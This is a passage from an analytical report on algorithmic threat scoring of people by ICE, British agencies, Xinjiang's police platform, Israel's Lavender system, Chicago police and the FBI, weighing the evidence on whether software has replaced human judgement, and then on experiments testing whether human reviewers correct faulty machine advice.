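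The best evidence of how officers use the app comes from a court case in Oregon, where an ICE officer compared it to Google Maps. The officer said it shows how many people are in an area and "what's the likelihood of them actually being there". The same officer did not know what data the "ELITE lead" for a raid was based on. ICE agents also testified that the app counts people with an "immigration nexus" in each place, a category that the ACLU describes as broad.

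A map of this kind can affect people who are not on it. In February 2026 the judge in the Oregon case, Mustafa Kasubhai, found that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they thought farm workers lived, Biometric Update reports. They watched blocks of flats before dawn, scanned number plates and stopped vehicles. If officers use ELITE to choose a building because 30 of its residents are in the database, the other residents will drive out past them too. Kasubhai ordered a preliminary injunction because the plaintiffs could probably show that ICE had made unlawful arrests without warrants. He faulted the officers for not properly assessing whether people were likely to escape before a warrant could arrive.

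The officer appears to have been free to ignore the lead, so the raid counts as a human decision under the test for autonomy. But it is hard to see what the officer could have checked. This may be a weakness in the test, because someone can approve a raid without knowing the evidence needed to judge it.

The information ICE and Palantir have released does not show whether either of the other conditions is met. How ELITE calculates confidence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the calculation changes with use. It is also unclear what officers record after a raid. If they go to an address for one man, find he has moved, and arrest his neighbour instead, the system might log a wrong address, a successful operation, or both. According to 404 Media, immigrant-rights lawyers have sued for contracts, training material and data-sharing agreements, which could provide some of the answers.

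### Whether software is replacing evidence

Laperruque calls the general problem "synthetic suspicion", meaning that AI now provides the justification for a police action, where evidence used to. He thinks the software is taking over officers' evaluations and decisions, and he argues that policymakers should act before this becomes normal. He cites the plate readers, the targeting teams, ELITE, and stops in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin that the ACLU's Jay Stanley collected. In one of Stanley's cases, from September 2025, an officer told a woman on a long road trip that her driving pattern had been flagged as suspicious.

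His strongest evidence concerns facial recognition, which identifies people rather than predicting what they will do. At least three people in the past year spent months in jail after a wrong match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had described a match by Mobile Fortify, the agency's face-scanning app, as a "definitive" finding about a person's status, which an officer could follow even if a birth certificate contradicted it. Thompson is a political opponent of the administration, but if his account is accurate, the software's output can override other evidence, not just substitute for it.

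Nobody has documented software replacing human decisions in the systems that flag people nobody had suspected. In each well-described case, a federal agent, an analyst or an immigration officer came between the data and the stop. The claim that officers act without evidence they could explain is much better supported. Babb did not know who "Kiki" was, and the officer in Oregon did not know why the map marked the place it did. Human hunches have the same defect, but a defence lawyer can question an agent who admits to having one.

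The most direct official reply came in 2024, two years before Laperruque's article, when a DHS spokesperson told AP that the department does not use AI outputs "as the sole basis for any law enforcement action", as Fortune reported. The Biden administration was then in office, and its rules on AI allowed security officials to waive some requirements. In 2026 CBP defended its targeting teams more generally, saying that their work complies with the law, privacy protections and oversight requirements, and that revealing its methods could compromise investigations and endanger agents and the public.

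CBP has a point about secrecy, because smugglers who knew which routes looked odd would take different ones. That is a reason not to publish the criteria, but a much weaker reason to hide from a court that a tip existed. The promise about a "sole basis" is also easier to keep than it sounds. Once a deputy has seen a car drift over a line, the flag is no longer the only reason for the stop, and the written record may not list it as a reason at all.

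### Britain

British systems mostly score people who already have a criminal record. Since 2014, probation staff in England and Wales have used the Ministry of Justice's Risk of Serious Recidivism score, which estimates the chance that a convicted person will commit a seriously harmful offence within two years. This threat score does not meet the criteria condition, because the ministry's statisticians set the weights, or the action condition, because probation officers consider the result alongside their own assessment.

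In *Automated Racism* (February 2025), Amnesty International UK counted 32 police forces that had used software to predict where crime would happen and 11 that had used it to assess individuals. In June 2025, the journalism unit Liberty Investigates reported that Bedfordshire Police was testing Nectar, a Palantir system that combines records from separate police databases into a single profile. Combining records does not itself mark anyone as dangerous, but it makes adding a score later much easier.

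A Ministry of Justice study on predicting who will kill has attracted the most attention. Officials first called it the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed it "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". The civil-liberties group Statewatch published documents about it in April 2025. Greater Manchester Police supplied records so that the ministry could test whether police data improved predictions of serious violence. Statewatch said that the data covered victims and people with no convictions, and included signs of poor mental health and self-harm. The ministry replied that it had used data only on people with at least one conviction, and that the project was for research. Police did share data, but the use of any resulting score on actual people was at most a possibility.

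Murder is so rare that most of the score's flags would be wrong even if the research went well. Suppose the ministry scored 500,000 people, of whom 100 would later kill someone, and its model had a likelihood ratio of 6, the top of the range Pollanen gives for violence-prediction tools. About one flag in 830 would be correct.

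## Threat scoring in Xinjiang and Gaza, where outside limits were weak

Alek Schott sued the county whose deputy had stopped him and won a jury verdict. The people whom security forces flagged in Xinjiang and Gaza had no realistic way to challenge the decision, and a flag could lead to a year in a camp or to an air strike. If software has replaced officials anywhere in defining who is dangerous, Xinjiang and Gaza are likely places to find it, because officials there faced few outside limits on what they could delegate to it.

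### The police app in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to nearly 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. In 2016 CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced a government contract for software that would predict terrorism from everyday behaviour. One of its subsidiaries supplies the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which collects data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and petrol stations and flags people for police to investigate.

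Most public knowledge of the platform's criteria comes from the phone app that officers use with it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. The app treated much lawful conduct as suspicious. Officers had to investigate people who used more electricity than normal, stayed abroad "too long" or filled up a car registered to somebody else. Other warning signs included avoiding the front door and using any of 51 internet tools, such as WhatsApp. A few criteria concerned religion, such as preaching the Quran without permission, and many had no clear connection to terrorism.

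Much of the platform appears to run on simple rules. For example, if the driver is not the car's registered owner, an officer must investigate the driver. A person has to write such a rule, so it is closer to the Los Angeles points system than to a trained model. The electricity rule may be different, because what counts as "normal" could change with everyone else's consumption. Human Rights Watch examined the app but not the central system, which it calls largely a black box, so the central system could be running a model that learns its own weights.

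An officer who received an electricity alert saw the dates and the meter reading, chose an explanation from a list that included new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation", and decided whether the police should investigate further. The officer could therefore formally clear the household. But the app also scored officials on how well they completed such tasks, and the authorities were detaining officials they thought disloyal. Clearing someone who later caused trouble was probably much riskier for an officer than referring someone harmless.

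### Relatives and new phone numbers

The platform's rules could add people to the list of suspects even if nobody changed the rules. One rule told officers to investigate the relatives of people newly detained for endangering security, and another covered the relatives of anyone the platform was monitoring. If police detained 1,000 people who each had four relatives not yet under suspicion, the first rule would produce 4,000 new investigations. If officers then detained half of those relatives, and each had four more, the next round would produce 8,000. Real families overlap, so the growth would slow, but the original 1,000 detentions would still lead to investigations of thousands of people whose own conduct had not changed.

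Investigations could also push people into doing something the platform counted as suspicious. An official phoned the mother of a woman Human Rights Watch calls Aylin and accused the mother of lying about when she got her phone number. Frightened, she used her son's identity card to get a new SIM card. A new number and a mismatched identity were both grounds for suspicion. Two days later, the authorities detained her and her son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin.

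### One week in June 2017

The app's code cannot show how many flagged people the police detained. Better evidence comes from the China Cables, classified Chinese documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in 2019. They include the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *“Integrated Joint Operation Platform” Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14*, which reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures from 19 to 25 June 2017.

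| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Put under "preventative surveillance" | 2,096 | 9% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

Excluding those the police temporarily could not detain, about 87% of the flagged people lost their liberty. The figures in the English translation do not all add up (the four prefectures' totals come to 24,612), but the errors are too small to change the overall finding.

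This table shows only that officials acted on the platform's flags. An agency that treated detention as proof of danger would conclude that the platform was right two-thirds of the time. But 3% of the people flagged went into criminal detention, the one outcome that would normally imply a suspected crime.

The party committee's instructions made mistakes even harder to discover. The committee called people whom officers could not easily check "risks within risks", so missing information counted against them. It told officials to enter "unreliable" people into the platform, which would then issue warnings about them, and it raised the hazard level of people with several tags. Public officials could write a guarantee through their employer if the police found no problem with them, but the bulletin mentions no similar option for farmers or shopkeepers.

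Another bulletin dealt with more than 1.8 million Uyghurs who used the file-sharing app Zapya, about one in six Uyghurs in the region. ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs ‘One by One’ for Using a Mobile App* quotes its instructions. Officers were to investigate users individually, and if they could not "eliminate" suspicion of a user, they were to send that person into "concentrated training". This reversed the burden of proof, because users had to provide evidence that they were harmless even if officers had no evidence that they were dangerous.

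These criteria look like the work of officials. In *Bulletin No. 9*, the party committee listed the "adjustment of identification models" among the measures it said had reduced communication between Xinjiang and the outside world. It did not explain who had adjusted the models or how, but presented the adjustment as part of its own campaign. Officials may also have decided in advance how many people to detain. ICIJ cites later reports that police in some southern villages had orders to round up nearly 40% of adults, which would mean that the platform's role there was to supply enough names.

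James Mulvenon, an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents, thinks the software had a larger role. He told ICIJ that the platform substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement and called it a "cybernetic brain". His account is hard to reconcile with the simple rules Human Rights Watch found in the app, though he could be right about the central system.

China's embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It said the camps were vocational centres, the trainees' freedom was guaranteed, and Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist incident. But Mulvenon found that the documents matched every classified Chinese template he had seen, and their account of the platform fits the app's code, which Human Rights Watch had obtained separately. The leaked figures and the code are much stronger evidence than the denial. Xinjiang had suffered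 serious violence, including riots in 2009 that killed nearly 200 people, but even if it did go three years without an attack, that would not show that the people in the table were dangerous.

### Lavender's 37,000 names

The evidence about Gaza is weaker because it depends mostly on anonymous sources. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had helped generate targets with AI during the war. They said the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

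By their account, the largest expansion of the criteria was a policy decision. In earlier wars, the army had used the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, it extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. This would expand the list from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, too many for officers to investigate individually, so the army turned to automation.

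The developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searched the rest of the population for people with similar traits. In a book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggested traits for this kind of system, such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. He expected people to choose the traits at first and the machine to find more by itself later.

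About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The officers said they were then expected to treat its selections almost as orders. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. With a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of them would not have been militants.

If Gaza had 30,000 militants among its 2.3 million people, Lavender would need a likelihood ratio of about 680 for 90 per cent of the people it flagged to be militants. That is more than a hundred times the best ratio Pollanen reports for violence-prediction tools. Membership of an organisation is probably easier to detect than future violence, because members contact each other, and small children are easy to rule out. But the check that produced the 90 per cent figure may also have been lenient. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender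 said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who did the check used the same loose definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as correctly identified.

Later checks were much quicker. B., a senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, to make sure the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Listening to a voice could reveal that a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but not that he had passed it to another man. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that militants had passed to a son, a brother or some other man.

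### When commanders demanded more targets

B. also said that his superiors shouted at the officers to bring more targets, and that on days when nobody's rating was high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the definition of a militant widened, he said, Lavender began flagging police officers and civil defence workers.

This kind of expansion can happen without a feedback loop or a self-learning system. Suppose that 3,000 people have ratings above 90, another 7,000 are in the eighties and 20,000 are in the seventies. If commanders want 500 targets a day, officers will get through the first group in six days and the second in another 14. From the 21st day, they will be choosing people in the seventies, although nobody has decided that a rating of 75 makes someone a militant.

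The 90% figure would then no longer apply. If the first 20,000 names are 90% correct and the next 17,000 only 50% correct, the whole list is 72% correct. Those percentages are invented, but any system that ranks people reasonably well will be wrong more often further down the list.

Other officers described the same pressure. One said he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The system alerted officers when a marked man came home, usually when his family was there too. The number of civilians the army would accept killing alongside a junior militant also changed. B. said it was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, which made attacks on family homes difficult, and that his superiors later raised it again.

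The claim about the threshold rests mainly on B.'s testimony, and some of the officers' accounts are hard to reconcile. An officer called C. said the targets never ran out because another 36,000 were always waiting. He and B. could both be right if C. meant everyone Lavender had marked and B. meant only those above the current threshold. The dates are harder to reconcile. The army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists after about two weeks, but an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another source said the list reached its widest extent a few weeks into the war. It is therefore unclear how long the practice lasted, or how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked.

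Still, demand for names is a plausible reason for criteria to widen outside Gaza too. Los Angeles required quiet areas to list as many chronic offenders as violent areas did, and the reported detention orders in Xinjiang would have had a similar effect. Human review is a weak safeguard against this because the reviewers usually answer to the same commanders who want the names. Fixing the threshold in advance and requiring someone outside the targeting unit to approve any change would help more.

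### The army's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claims. It told the Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one, and that the "system" in question was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer statement from June 2024, last updated in October 2026, the IDF added that an analyst must identify every target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. It also said that a person's presence in Lavender cannot by itself make them a target.

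Some of the army's account is compatible with the officers' testimony, because the army mostly described its rules and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But the two accounts conflict on whether Lavender rated people. The best support for the officers is a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, which +972 Magazine obtained as a recording. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said that his staff rank the results and set a threshold. He also said that people make the decisions, and he may have been talking about a different system, since the army had used the one he described in 2021.

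The six officers' testimony is more credible because it reflects badly on them, and the army has an obvious interest in denying it. However, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems.

Later criticism has not removed that difficulty. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Emelie Andersin argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that a brief check of a target's sex cannot satisfy the legal duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. In the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender unlawful. Andersin's argument is persuasive if the officers told the truth,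 but it relies on their account and so cannot confirm it.

### Who decided in Xinjiang and Gaza

The first condition for an autonomous threat system is that it changes its own criteria, and neither system is known to have done so. In Xinjiang, officials appear to have written the rules and adjusted the models. In Gaza, according to the officers, people chose the training data and moved the threshold. The Unit 8200 commander's book describes a machine that finds new traits by itself, which would come closer to meeting the condition, but the book is not evidence that Lavender worked that way.

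Both systems came much closer to meeting the action condition. An officer in Xinjiang could mark a household as harmless, and an Israeli officer could reject a name. But under the test, a human check counts only if the person has real authority to refuse, and there is good reason to doubt that either officer did. The officer in Xinjiang risked punishment for being too lenient. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If the army's account is correct, Lavender does not meet the action condition at all, because an analyst investigated each person and a commander then decided whether to strike.

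The platform in Xinjiang came closest to confirming its own flags. Under its rules, one person's detention was a reason to investigate their relatives, and the party committee had officers enter people they considered unreliable. But officers recorded the results, so humans were still involved in the confirmation. It is not publicly known whether the results of strikes went back into Lavender's training data.

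On this evidence, institutions used software to apply definitions of danger that they had chosen themselves. The software still mattered, because the Israeli army could hardly have gone through 2.3 million people by its old method. Automation removed that practical limit on how broad a definition it could use. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, goes further and argues that AI also made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. B. defended the automation, saying that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". Its scores were probably less affected by vengeance than a grieving soldier's judgment, but that is little reassurance if frightened or angry commanders were setting the threshold.

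The software did decide one kind of question that officials had left open. One of +972 Magazine's sources asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary counts as an operative, and whether someone who has left the organisation does. An officer could have answered in writing, but with Lavender the answer depended on how closely the person's phone records and contacts resembled those of the people in the training data. An officer who checked only for a male voice would not have known that the person's status was open to question.

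### Newer Chinese systems

*How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study by the research group C4ADS of more than 300,000 procurement records on digital surveillance in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. These records are good evidence of official priorities because agencies write tenders for suppliers, not for the foreign press. They show less clearly which systems the authorities use, and a contract does not show how well a system works or whom it flags.

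Suppliers' own claims deserve less trust. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reports from a police equipment fair in Beijing where companies advertised cameras they said could measure suspects' vital signs and even their core motivation. If police added such readings to a threat score, a nervous person's score could rise simply because an officer was questioning them.

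China has also widened the range of conduct that officials may punish. A law on ethnic unity that took effect in 2026 forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" that unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could provide enough labour to enforce such a broad law. This is a prediction, not evidence that a language model already decides who has broken the law. But the law's wording would suit a language model better than it would suit fixed rules like those in the Xinjiang app. A programmer can write a rule about who fills up whose car, but would struggle to write one for every remark a parent might make. If officials asked a language model to find violations of the phrase they had chosen, the model would have to work out what the phrase covered.

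## Whether the systems reduce harm and what the public accepts

Defenders of threat scoring usually start with violence in ordinary cities rather than with Xinjiang or Gaza. A small share of people commit most of that violence, and police have limited time, so defenders argue that officers should focus on the people most likely to shoot someone or be shot.

Officers already make such predictions from experience. Mourtgos asked the National Academies workshop whether it is better for predictions to stay "in people's heads" or to come from a system whose formula and data people can examine. If a formula adds 0.8 for each of Owen Pratt's arrests, his lawyer can at least dispute that number, whereas an officer's hunch that Pratt is dangerous gives the lawyer nothing to check.

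An algorithm may also be better than police at identifying high-risk people. In Philadelphia, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe and George Kikuchi of the city's police asked officers on the gun violence task force, and a group of police analysts, to name the highest-risk people in their districts. An algorithm designed to find the people likely to do the most harm significantly outperformed both groups. This is good evidence that the algorithm ranks people well, but it does not show that using it made anyone safer.

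Some researchers add that wrongly listing someone probably does less harm than missing a future killer. That depends on whether the police offer the person help or raid his house. Chicago wanted to use both kindness and threats. Digital Trends reported that Christopher Mallette, who ran the city's Violence Reduction Strategy group, wanted people on the list to see "the carrot and the stick".

Some supporters of prediction do not want to score people. Gilad (2026), in *The next policing revolution is preventing crime before it happens*, proposes using AI to connect warning signs recorded by separate agencies, such as broken street lights, complaints from businesses and a rise in emergency-room admissions. A person would then assess any resulting warning, and the system would not label anyone a future offender.

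The argument about inspection is the best of these, but it requires that somebody do the inspecting and that the formula determine the list. In Chicago, police staff reviewed the first list and changed some of the names based on their own intelligence, so nobody could tell from the formula alone why a particular man was on it.

### What happened to 426 people in Chicago

The main test of a list of people is RAND's study of that first version, *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016). The list named 426 people and went to district commanders in March 2013. The department refused to choose names at random, which would have allowed the cleanest comparison. Instead, each district was supposed to list its 20 highest scorers, plus everyone with the maximum score. Quiet districts therefore listed people with fairly low scores, while staff left some high scorers in violent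 districts off the list. This let the researchers compare people on the list with people who had similar scores but were not on it.

The researchers started with 17,754 people whom the police had arrested with a future homicide victim, or with someone who had been arrested with one. They estimated each person's probability, p, of being listed and gave the unlisted people a weight of p / (1 − p), so someone with a 20% chance of being listed counted as a quarter of a person and someone with an 80% chance counted as four. The weighted group was about as informative as 273 equally weighted people. It closely matched the list on age and previous arrests. Its average risk score was still lower (209 against 269), and the researchers adjusted for that.

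Over the next year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city's homicides fell by about four a month after the list came out. The researchers found similar drops when they tested release dates up to seven months earlier or later, so the fall was probably part of an existing decline.

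Saunders and colleagues suspect that some officers used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened. If those arrests were correct, solving the cases was a benefit, although not the one the programme was meant to provide. The listed people may also have differed from the others in some unrecorded way. Either way, these arrests are the closest thing in Chicago's history to evidence for the first half of a feedback loop, because Version 5 of the model counted such arrests.

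The study tested the list more than any programme built around it. The list did not come up in 33 of the 48 presentations the researchers watched at the department's management meetings. In most districts, the only response was to contact the people on it. Seven of the 22 districts sent officers to find them, ten told officers to approach anyone on the list they happened to notice, and five did some of each. Hollywood, citing a reviewer, told ABC7 Chicago that nobody should expect much from just handing out a list.

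The police replied in a press release, quoted by the AI Incident Database, that RAND had evaluated "a very early version". That was true, but the department had no evaluation of a later version to offer.

A stronger objection is that the study could easily have missed a real effect on deaths. Hollywood told the workshop that three of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year were on the list. If the programme had halved deaths among listed people from six to three, the drop would have been hard to distinguish from chance, which would produce a figure that low about 15% of the time without any programme. Non-fatal shootings are a better test because they are more common, but the groups were still small. The list also included so few of the victims that preventing all three deaths would have reduced the city's homicides by less than 1%, although the programme might also have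 stopped listed people from killing others.

### Trials with places, and with people but no software

Most field trials of predictive policing concern places, and their results conflict. Mohler (2015) compared patrols in places chosen by software with patrols in places chosen by a crime analyst. The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analyst did. Patrols guided by the software reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while those guided by the analyst had no significant effect. Developers of the software co-wrote the study. In Louisiana, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood found no reduction in property crime compared with ordinary hot-spot policing (*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*). They could not tell whether this was because the idea was wrong, the trial was too small or some officers had not followed the plan.

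Neither trial scored people, so neither can show whether a list like Chicago's would work. A patrol car may deter anyone who sees it, but a list helps only if the police do something useful with the people on it.

The best evidence for concentrating on particular people comes from focused deterrence, in which police and community partners warn people at high risk of violence and offer them help. A 2012 review by Braga and Weisburd found this approach promising. But police and community members chose the people without predictive software, and the studies mostly measured crime in the area instead of following the people chosen.

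Success can also be hard to recognise in the records. If the police protect a woman and her husband never attacks her again, her file shows no further violence. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) points to this problem in VioGén, a Spanish system that predicts the risk of domestic violence. When nobody records what the police did, a case where they prevented violence looks low-risk. A model that learned from such files would give similar women lower scores, and this feedback loop would dangerously narrow the criteria for who counts as at risk.

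### The FBI's figures for 2026

The FBI has made much bigger claims than Chicago did. Its deputy director, Christopher Raia, says AI helps the bureau identify threats and act on them faster, according to CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*. On the public tip line, software transcribes and summarises calls, looks for related complaints and gives every tip a "lead value" so that examiners see the most threatening tips first, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026). Because a tip often names somebody, the lead value can work much like a threat score, even though it ranks tips rather than people.

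AI could well save the FBI time, but the published figures do not measure time saved. Kash Patel said in September that AI use at the FBI had risen by 605% since he became director. Ferreira (2026), in *Kash Patel says that AI use at the FBI has 'increased by 605%'*, calls this figure "seemingly unsupported". Even if it is right, it measures only how often staff use AI, not what they find with it.

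Patel also told senators that in 18 months the FBI had stopped 1,100 people from carrying out terrorist attacks and arrested 4,260 people linked to foreign terrorist organisations, 38% more than in the previous 18 months (IANS, *FBI stopped 1,100 potential attackers*, 2026). These totals cover all of the bureau's work, with or without AI. Some of the 38% increase may come from the 2025 designation of cartels as terrorist organisations, which could add arrests of their members to the total.

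In May, Patel wrote that the FBI had located 6,300 missing children in 2025 "largely" because of AI. His written testimony the next day, *Statement of Kash Patel* (2026), gives a total of over 6,000, up 30% from 2024, and does not mention AI as a reason. If the total was 6,300 and the rise was 30%, the FBI found about 4,850 in 2024, when by Patel's account it had no AI. That leaves an increase of about 1,450 that AI might explain, but the three special operations the FBI ran against child abuse in 2025 may also have contributed.

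The bureau was already using AI before Patel arrived. In September 2024 its then deputy director, Paul Abbate, cited the tip line as a place where AI was helping to sort data, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The tip line received about 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day at the time, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Patel says that people alone "would never sift through them all", but another FBI official had told MeriTalk that a person assessed every tip, with AI helping to set priorities. The new tools should therefore be compared with the old ones rather than with having no AI.

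The FBI could test the new software by giving examiners a random half of the tips in the order it suggests and the other half in the order the old method would have produced. If one tip in 1,000 is serious, each half would contain nearly 800 serious tips a year. The bureau could compare how long those tips waited and how many examiners wrongly dismissed. The people who later decide which tips were serious should not see the lead values, because a high value might influence their answer. Some serious tips would wait longer under whichever method turned out worse, so the FBI might prefer to begin with old tips.

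Patel says AI helped the FBI prevent a massacre at a school in North Carolina. That would be an enormous benefit, but we can't credit it to the software without knowing how long the same tip would have waited otherwise.

### Why a useful system can still expand

Even if the FBI ran this test and the new software performed clearly better, the result would not show that the software's criteria had stayed the same. Examiners could reach bomb threats an hour sooner while the software scored angry complaints about politicians higher each month. The test would measure the hour saved but not the growing number of people under investigation.

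Officials can be encouraged to expand a system when it appears to work. Los Angeles extended its programme after homicides fell in the first area, although the city's inspectors later found no strong evidence that the programme had reduced crime.

A lack of measured benefit does not show that a system is expanding. Chicago's first list had no detectable effect on whether people were shot, and its 426 names stayed the same throughout the pilot. Evaluating harm helps a city decide whether a list is worth having at its present size, but finding out whether the criteria are widening requires tracking who gets flagged and why.

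### What people accept when they discuss it

Jorgensen and colleagues brought 30 people together in Britain for a day: 15 from the police, 11 community representatives and four academics. They considered 13 uses of AI in policing, working in six mixed groups that were reshuffled at lunchtime. For each use, a group received a short information sheet and chose green (deploy with minimal checks), amber (deploy only in specific contexts, with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy). The organisers asked them to think about racial bias but did not tell them how to weigh it.

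The groups mostly began by asking whether the tool worked. They then asked whether it would bring a real benefit and whether everyone would share it. They were more willing to accept tools that gave an officer information than tools that might in effect make the decision.

Scoring individuals for their risk of reoffending received the worst ratings. All four groups that rated it chose red, and they objected more to the idea itself than to how the police might carry it out. Some participants suggested asking what would help a person avoid reoffending, such as housing or work, instead of predicting whether they would reoffend.

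All three groups that rated crime hot spot maps chose amber, as did all three that rated live facial recognition. Their conditions for facial recognition included using it only for serious crimes and being open about who is on the watchlist. A police force that later used it to look for cannabis users could not claim these groups' approval.

The groups split on predicting who will become a victim (three amber, two red) and on AI advice about whether to continue an investigation (two amber, three red). According to the paper's abstract, participants rejected three uses "outright", but of these, only individual risk scoring was marked red by every group that rated it.

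This evidence helps explain people's reasons but doesn't reliably show how many people share them. The organisers recruited mainly through a national plan to reduce racial disparities in policing, so people who refuse to work with the police were missing. Jorgensen and colleagues say that citing their work as evidence of public support for any technology would be a misuse of it. Not all police officers are keen on these technologies either. Jorgensen and colleagues cite an earlier study that interviewed 40 people working for Police Scotland and found them averse to both predictive risk assessment and facial recognition.

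Survey results are more favourable. Mourtgos told the workshop about a large, representative survey, published by Schiff and colleagues in 2023, which found that people support algorithmic policing and crime prediction. Support was much higher for local agencies than for federal ones, which is a disadvantage for the FBI and the Border Patrol. The researchers had expected more support for software that looks for misconduct by officers than for software that predicts crime by the public, but support was about the same for both.

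The National Academies' account of the survey omits the number of people asked and the wording of the questions. The wording could matter a great deal, because someone who accepts a map of likely burglaries but rejects a score for Owen could answer yes if asked whether the police should use AI to predict crime.

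## Tests of whether human reviewers correct the machine

The British groups distinguish between informing an officer and making the decision, but the same tool can do either, depending partly on the officer. An officer who reads the file, disagrees with the score and acts on that disagreement has made a decision, while one who confirms whatever score appears has left the decision to the software, even if the score is officially advisory.

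People often call this rubber-stamping. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes an explanation that officials do it because they lack "the time, context or skills" to decide properly, and adds that some may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. For a review to be meaningful, the reviewer therefore needs time to examine the case, evidence that does not come from the score, and authority to refuse without penalty.

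Several reviewers in the earlier cases lacked at least one of these. The Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each name lacked time, although *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. The immigration officer in Oregon lacked independent evidence, and officers in Xinjiang risked punishment for being too lenient.

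A reviewer could have all four and still follow bad advice. Experiments can measure how often this happens, because the researchers know which advice was wrong.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds a teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the opinion was right.

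People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. A little knowledge may make people too trusting. But changing an answer was sometimes right, so these figures measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

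In May 2025 Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They concentrated on the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the survey group about 18%, after adjustment for factors such as age and practice scores. The paper's headline rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower, apparently because they also count rounds in which the AI was right.

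The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish that, because the cadets were volunteers from one course and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. They responded sensibly to information about the adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that it had been extensively tested.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably far too high, because it seems to include nearly every trial, even those in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change. With five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials, and the study counts 516.

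Reviewers of threat scores have a harder job than the cadets, who could use the shape of a wing to work out whose aircraft it was. Nothing in Owen Pratt's file shows whether he will hurt somebody.

### Defendants, job applicants and teachers

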